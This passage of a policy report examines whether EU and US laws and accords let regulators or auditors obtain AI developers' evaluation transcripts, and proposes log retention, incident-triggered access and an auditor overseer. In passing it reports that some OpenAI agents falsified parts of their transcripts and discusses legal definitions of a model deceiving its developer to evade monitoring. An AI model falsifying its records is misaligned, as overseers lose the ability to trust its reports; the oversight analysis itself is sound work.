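| Disclosure through a regulator (Tamiflu) | About four years from request to full reports | Anyone who asks the EMA | Mainly bad publicity for Roche | Everyone, with redactions |
| Exclusion from a market (Chinese auditors) | Two years from the Act to full access | The PCAOB's inspectors | Loss of US listings | Inspectors; the public gets summary reports |
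| Researchers' right (X) | 104 days from DRI's request to the judgment; about three years from the start of the Commission's case to the deadline for changes | Eligible researchers; the Commission | Fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover, or penalty payments set by a court | Researchers; the public gets their findings |

The times are not strictly comparable, because two of the cases began with a request and the others with a petition or a new law. The Kenyan case was fast because the constitution set a deadline, which also left IEBC one day to comply with a complicated order. Courts can also move quickly under ordinary law, as DRI's second suit showed, but only if the applicant has funding, a narrow request and proof of urgency.

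Kenya's remedy, an adverse inference, also differs from a fine because it counts the withholding of records against the institution's claim. A rich company may choose to pay a fine to keep its records secret, and its claim still stands. Because an adverse inference can discredit a claim that is true, a court should draw one only after it has made a clear order, allowed a realistic time to comply and considered the institution's excuse. Otherwise an honest authority with a broken server could have a correctly counted election overturned.

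The threat of exclusion produced the most intrusive access, but only for government inspectors. A shareholder who doubts a Chinese company's accounts still cannot read the working papers, and the board's public reports do not name the companies whose audits had problems. The Tamiflu reports are the only records of the four that anyone can now read. They took the longest to obtain and were already old when they arrived, because most of the trials had finished before governments bought their stockpiles.

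## Whether the law can make AI developers hand over evaluation logs

In December 2026, the European Union had the only AI law in force in Europe or the United States that could require a developer to hand over individual evaluation logs. The logs would go to the European Commission, not to an outside evaluator. Illinois will give auditors a right of access from 2028, and a bill in the US Congress would go further.

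The practical value of these laws depends on whether they cover individual evaluation runs or only summaries, who may see the records, whether the developer has to keep them, what happens if it refuses to comply, and whether the public gets to read anything.

### The EU's powers

The EU AI Act covers companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU, wherever they are based. The Commission has been able to enforce these companies' duties since 2 August 2026, and it sent its first binding requests for information that month.

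Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the technical documentation developers must keep, plus any further information it needs to judge whether they are complying. For the most capable models, the documentation includes evaluation results, but a summary could satisfy that requirement. Transcripts would count as further information, so the Commission has to say why it needs them. It must also set a deadline.

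Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the answers are not enough or if it is investigating a risk that could affect the whole EU. The experts can use the developer's programming interface or other technical means, and can ask for source code. They can run new tests this way, but Article 92 does not mention logs of earlier tests, so experts who want those would need the Commission to request them under Article 91.

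Under Article 101, a company that refuses to provide information or model access, or gives an incomplete or misleading answer, can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Officials have to protect trade secrets, so the public would not normally see the records.

Companies can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025). Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined. Signatories send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each of their most capable models, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office can later ask for a larger random sample.

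Five sample transcripts show what a test looked like but are far too few to check its result. If a model broke its instructions in 10% of runs, five random transcripts would have a 41% chance of including at least one such run. If it broke them in 20 of 10,000 runs, the chance would be about 1%. The right to request more transcripts is therefore much more useful than the first five.

The Code also requires independent external evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The evaluators should get enough time, model access and information, which may include the results of past tests. Developers must keep their documentation for ten years after putting a model on the market. But the documentation describes the evaluations and their results, so a developer could keep all of it and still delete most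 of the transcripts.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. With each new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and describe the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The law gives neither those evaluators nor the state a right to the underlying transcripts. A developer may redact trade secrets from what it publishes and must keep the redacted material for five years, but this retention requirement does not cover transcripts that it never included in the published documents.

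The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for a third party to repeat them, and to keep those records for as long as the model was in use plus five years. The state then amended the act to follow California's law closely. California's law has no such requirement, and New York's probably did not survive the amendment, so it is not a reliable basis for requesting records. The final act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

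Neither state requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). In California, SB 813 proposed that the state approve private bodies to verify the safety of AI models, and AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors with rules on their conduct. Both ideas could make auditors more trustworthy, but as drafted in 2025, neither bill gave an auditor the right to demand a log from an unwilling developer. Virginia has passed a law on independent verifiers, but it imposes no requirements on anyone outside the state government, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

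### Why the attack on Hugging Face triggered no report

SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. Goyal and colleagues point out that the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face did not count as one, because the definition focuses on death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk.

The definition, which Illinois later copied, has four parts. Two of them cover theft of or tampering with a model's weights and loss of control of a model, but only if somebody is killed or injured. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The attack did not come close to meeting any of these three.

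Only the fourth part is open to argument. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". Some of OpenAI's agents had falsified parts of their transcripts, which looks like deception of this kind. Goyal and colleagues read the law as excluding behaviour during an evaluation, but the exclusion covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". The benchmark in July was designed to test hacking, not deception of the developer, so the exclusion may not have applied. OpenAI could still have argued that the deception did not materially increase catastrophic risk, and the law lets the developer make that judgement first.

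A report needs to contain only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the model was in internal use, so it would not have had to include the transcripts anyway.

### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois enacted SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in July 2026. It requires every developer with annual revenue above $500 million to hire an independent auditor each year, starting on 1 January 2028. The auditor must have "access to all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of anything the law requires the developer to publish.

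The act does not mention transcripts, so whether an auditor needs them depends on the scope of the audit. The auditor checks compliance with all of Section 10, which requires the developer to follow its own safety framework and bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor can therefore argue that checking a statement about a dangerous capability requires reading the transcripts of the test runs behind it. This reading seems sound, but no court has considered it, and the act does not say who decides if the developer disagrees.

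The developer may insist that the auditor work on its premises, and may restrict copying and even note-taking. On-site review is a reasonable precaution, but a ban on notes is much harder to defend because it would stop the auditor from recording even the transcripts' hashes.

The auditor's report must describe any material failure to comply, the methods used and the kind of information reviewed. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days. It must also describe and justify each redaction as far as confidentiality allows. The developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward. No similar rule applies to the transcripts.

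DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. But the act exempts unredacted reports and auditors' working papers from freedom-of-information requests if the state obtains them, so the legislators evidently expected that officials might get some.

The bill met two main objections before it passed. The Republican leader in the state senate, John Curran, said he saw nothing to stop his next-door neighbour from acting as an auditor, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. Amendments then required auditors to demonstrate competence, including experience working with specialists in frontier AI safety. A representative of TechNet, a technology industry group, still objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" about compliance.

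That is a fair criticism of an audit that assesses whether a company's safety practices are adequate, but it applies less to one that checks whether 2,000 test runs took place and whether the published score matches them.

The act also bars an auditor if either side has a financial interest in the other. It does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether the term covers a wider business relationship, such as Accenture's arrangement to promote Anthropic's products.

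### A federal bill and a voluntary accord

The strongest access terms are in the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), which was still a bill in December 2026. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it to turn one part of their earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, into legislation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action after the House referred it to two committees on 23 July. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it passes first.

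The bill would require large developers to have an annual audit of whether they follow their own safety framework. "Very large" developers (those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years) would also have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), an auditor licensed by the Commerce Department. The IVO would judge whether the company's safeguards are good enough and report at least every six months.

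An IVO could demand unredacted "materials, records, personnel, systems, and all other information reasonably necessary" for its work. The company could impose only security rules "narrowly tailored" to protect its secrets, and the IVO's report would have to describe any material limit on its access. The company and the IVO would both keep the report and its supporting materials for at least five years, and the government could see them on request.

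This is close to what an evaluator needs to check a published score, but it may not cover failed runs that the developer drops. If the IVO never learns of such a run, the transcript might not count as material supporting the report, so the developer could delete it. A rule covering every run anyone starts would close this gap.

The bill would also stop states from enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in areas such as third-party audits. Lawyers could argue about whether "new" exempts laws passed before the federal one, but the sponsors seem to want a single national rule. If the bill is read that way, Illinois could no longer require its audits. The federal audits could start as late as a year after enactment, and the IVO assessments as late as a year after the first suitable licence, so for a time there might be no compulsory audits.

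The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders, And Super Intelligence Task* (2026). Six companies agreed to have internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to review the audits. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism.

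The companies met officials on 3 December and agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They aim to have the board committees meet by 31 January 2027. The public can check whether the companies meet these dates, but neither the accord's four commitments nor the new milestones give the auditor a right to see particular records.

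The table compares the position under each.

| | Individual runs? | Who may see them | Must they be kept? | If the developer refuses | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, if the Commission shows it needs them | Commission | Documentation, but not expressly transcripts | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Normally nothing |
| EU Code of Practice | Five random samples per evaluation, more on request | AI Office | Documentation, for ten years | The Act's powers still apply | Summaries where needed |
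| California SB 53 | No | Nobody outside | Redacted material, for five years | No access right to enforce | Framework and summaries |
| New York RAISE Act | No | Nobody outside | Duty to keep replicable test records probably dropped | No access right to enforce | Framework and summaries |
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Yes, if "reasonably necessary" | Auditor | Audit report, but not transcripts | Possible fine of up to $1 million, then $3 million | Redacted audit report |
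| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Yes, if "reasonably necessary" | Auditor; government for supporting materials | Supporting materials, for five years (very large developers) | Up to $1 million a day, and a court order | Redacted audit report |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | No legal penalty | Not specified |

### If a developer refuses

Suppose a developer announces, based on 2,000 test runs, that its new model cannot give expert help with making a biological weapon. An auditor asks for all 2,000 transcripts. The developer refuses, and offers the average score and 50 transcripts that it chose itself.

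The auditor has good reason to want more. The average score doesn't show whether the model failed because it lacked the ability, refused the task or had broken tools, and the developer might leave the runs with refusals or broken tools out of the 50.

In the EU, an outside evaluator cannot force a developer to hand over evaluation transcripts. If the developer refuses, the evaluator can tell the AI Office, provided their contract allows it, and the Commission can then request the transcripts. It must tie the request to one of the developer's legal duties, such as evaluating the model properly. If the developer still refuses, the Commission can fine it or appoint experts to test the model again. A new test might show whether the model is dangerous but not whether the original claim was honest. The evaluator may never see the transcripts, even if the Commission obtains them.

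In California, auditors have only the rights in their contracts. The state's attorney general can sue over a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, and could demand records during the lawsuit. But the attorney general needs some reason to think the statement is false before suing, and the best evidence may be in the transcripts. An employee could supply that evidence, and California lets certain employees sue if the company retaliates against them (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). New York's act has no protection for whistleblowers, so coming forward is riskier for employees there.

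From 2028 an auditor in Illinois could cite the access clause. If the developer still refused, the auditor could record the refusal in the report, conclude that the developer had not substantially complied, or decline to sign. Only the attorney general could take the developer to court. The act's list of punishable violations covers failing to have an audit "as required", but the list does not include refusing particular records. The attorney general would have to argue that an audit without the necessary records is not the audit the law requires. That argument should be strong when the missing transcripts are the only evidence for a major claim, and weaker if the auditor received 1,900 of the 2,000 transcripts.

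The maximum fine for a first violation would be $1 million, or 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the law covers. A company that feared what the transcripts contained might decide to pay. The published report would probably worry it more, since customers and journalists would learn that the auditor had asked for the records and not received them. The company could try to redact that passage, but it would have difficulty explaining why the refusal itself is a trade secret.

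Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO would have to describe the refusal in its report and could refer it to the US attorney general. The attorney general could seek a fine for every day the refusal continued, and an injunction ordering the developer to comply. A year of fines at the maximum rate would come to $365 million, more than a fifth of the average annual revenue of the smallest company in the top tier. The injunction matters even more, because it could force the developer to hand over the transcripts, whereas a company can pay a fine and still keep them secret. The developer could still tell the court that a random sample of 300 would be enough. That would be true for some claims, so the auditor should be ready to explain why checking this claim requires every run.

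An auditor hired under the White House accord could complain to the board committee, which is supposed to make the company fix problems. If the committee did nothing, the auditor could resign.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could also demand the transcripts without any new AI law, because it enforces the ban on deceptive business practices and a false safety claim might well count as deceptive. It has opened an investigation into several leading AI companies, and the law firm Baker Botts expects it to compel testimony and documents. However, the FTC would use the transcripts to build its own case and would have no duty to share them with an auditor.

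Kenya's Supreme Court treated a refusal as evidence against the claim in 2017, but none of these laws does so. Legislators could add a milder rule. If a developer withheld the records behind a safety claim after a clear request and a realistic deadline, it would have to withdraw the claim or label it unverified. Nobody would have to decide that the claim was false, and the developer could not escape the requirement by paying a fine.

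### Requiring developers to keep their logs

Developers can't hand over logs they have deleted, so a law could require them to keep the log of every safety test, including abandoned runs, for five years.

Storing transcripts would cost little. At about four bytes a token, a test with 10,000 runs averaging 2 million tokens each would produce 80 gigabytes of transcripts, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Saving a copy of each run's files and computing environment would take far more space, so the rule could require those copies only for runs that a safety report relies on.

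The law should also specify what a log must contain. Otherwise, a developer worried about future requests might record less. The outside review of OpenAI's transcripts in August 2026 had to estimate when most actions happened because the transcripts did not include the times.

Developers can object that a large archive of dangerous transcripts would attract thieves, which is a real risk, but they can encrypt the archive and keep it off the internet. The trade-secret objection is weak because keeping a log doesn't disclose it to anybody. The rule should cover only tests, since forcing companies to keep customers' conversations for years would harm privacy for little benefit. With these precautions, mandatory retention has the best balance of benefits and drawbacks among the proposals, and it would help even if legislators couldn't agree on who should get access to the logs.

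### Automatic access after a serious incident

Brundage and colleagues recommend a new review after serious incidents, because such incidents can make an earlier audit's conclusions out of date. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department order an extra assessment after a critical safety incident but would not require it to, so an official who wanted to avoid a dispute with a company could decline to order one.

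Automatic access would remove that discretion, but it would make the definition of an incident much more important. California's definition is too narrow, since it did not cover the July attack on Hugging Face. The FRONTIER Act drops the requirement for death or injury and includes "loss of control" of a model, which would probably have covered that attack. But the bill does not define the phrase, and if it covered every case of an agent deleting the wrong file, investigators would waste most of their time.

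A practical trigger would be a model gaining unauthorised access to a system outside the company. Investigators can usually establish that quickly, and the victim can report it even if the developer does not. The law could also require the developer to preserve all the relevant records immediately, then give a regulator about a week to decide who should read them. If the incident turned out to be minor, the company would have lost very little.

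Security matters more after an incident than in a routine audit, because the transcripts may contain working attacks that nobody has yet defended against. This is a reason to let only a few vetted investigators read them at first, on the company's premises, but not a reason to let the company choose the investigators.

### An overseer for the auditors

Under most of these arrangements the developer picks and pays its auditor, so the auditor has a reason not to object if the developer refuses to hand over logs. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, the US board that inspects financial auditors. The government would approve the non-profit's standards, and the non-profit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

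Such an overseer could read an auditor's working papers and see whether the auditor had asked for the right transcripts, accepted a poor excuse or ignored a bad result. It could also settle disputes over what is "reasonably necessary" faster than a court. If several companies refused to hand over the same kind of record, it could write a rule on it.

The overseer could be captured. Few people understand frontier models, and many of them have worked for the companies or hope to. Politicians may also appoint people who don't want strict audits. The Trump administration might do so, since Trump has praised "tremendous self-policing". It would help to publish the overseer's inspection results and to fund it through a compulsory levy on all large developers, so that no single company could threaten its budget.

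The FRONTIER Act deals with capture partly through licensing. An IVO would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and disclose its funding. It could lose its licence if a model it had approved proved to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix, so it would have a strong reason to report problems it finds.

Another part of the bill would work against that by protecting licensed IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophic harm unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Without some protection, few organizations might accept the work, since one disaster could bankrupt them. But an IVO that carelessly missed the warning signs in a log would owe the victims nothing. A cap on damages, or compulsory insurance, would protect IVOs while still giving them a reason to be careful.

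Cost is a weaker objection for companies of this size. One of the teams that OpenAI agreed to host has six people for four months, or two person-years. If each person costs $500,000 a year, the team costs $1 million, or 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company that Illinois covers. The company's own staff would also have to find records and answer questions, which might cost more. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that critics of the earlier federal draft called its audits "aggressive", which could be true for a start-up. A shortage of qualified auditors is likely to be a bigger problem than their fees.

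### Protecting researchers and employees

A safe harbour is a rule that protects people from legal action if they meet certain conditions. Researchers who test a model for dangerous behaviour may break its terms of use, and the company could close their accounts or sue. Brundage and colleagues want governments and developers to protect good-faith research if the researchers follow accepted practices. The EU's Code already asks its signatories not to retaliate against independent evaluators who test responsibly and wait a short time before publishing vulnerabilities.

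Companies can reasonably worry that criminals would pose as researchers. Conditions such as registration, a ban on accessing other people's data and prompt reporting of security flaws would reduce that danger. But a safe harbour only helps researchers produce their own transcripts and gives them no right to the developer's.

Protecting employees who report concerns may do more to reveal withheld logs, because employees know which tests were run. Illinois protects staff who assess or manage safety incidents when they report serious concerns to state or federal authorities or to certain people inside the company, but the auditor is not among the listed recipients. An employee who told the auditor about an unreported test might therefore have less protection than one who told the attorney general, even though the auditor is best placed to use the information. A short amendment could add auditors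 to the list.

The earlier federal draft included a section to protect employees and contractors who provided information about violations of AI law, but the FRONTIER Act does not.

### Buying only from developers that open their logs

Governments can also ask for access as customers. Brundage and colleagues recommend that public bodies require audits before they buy AI systems for uses such as health and defence. A contract could specify which evaluation logs an auditor must be able to read, which is more precise than "reasonably necessary". This works only on companies that want to sell to the government, just as the threat to remove Chinese companies from American stock markets works only on those that want to be listed there. It also wouldn't cover models that a developer keeps for its own use.

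The FRONTIER Act would still let states set terms for the AI systems their own governments buy. A state that lost the power to order an audit could therefore refuse to buy from a developer that would not allow one.
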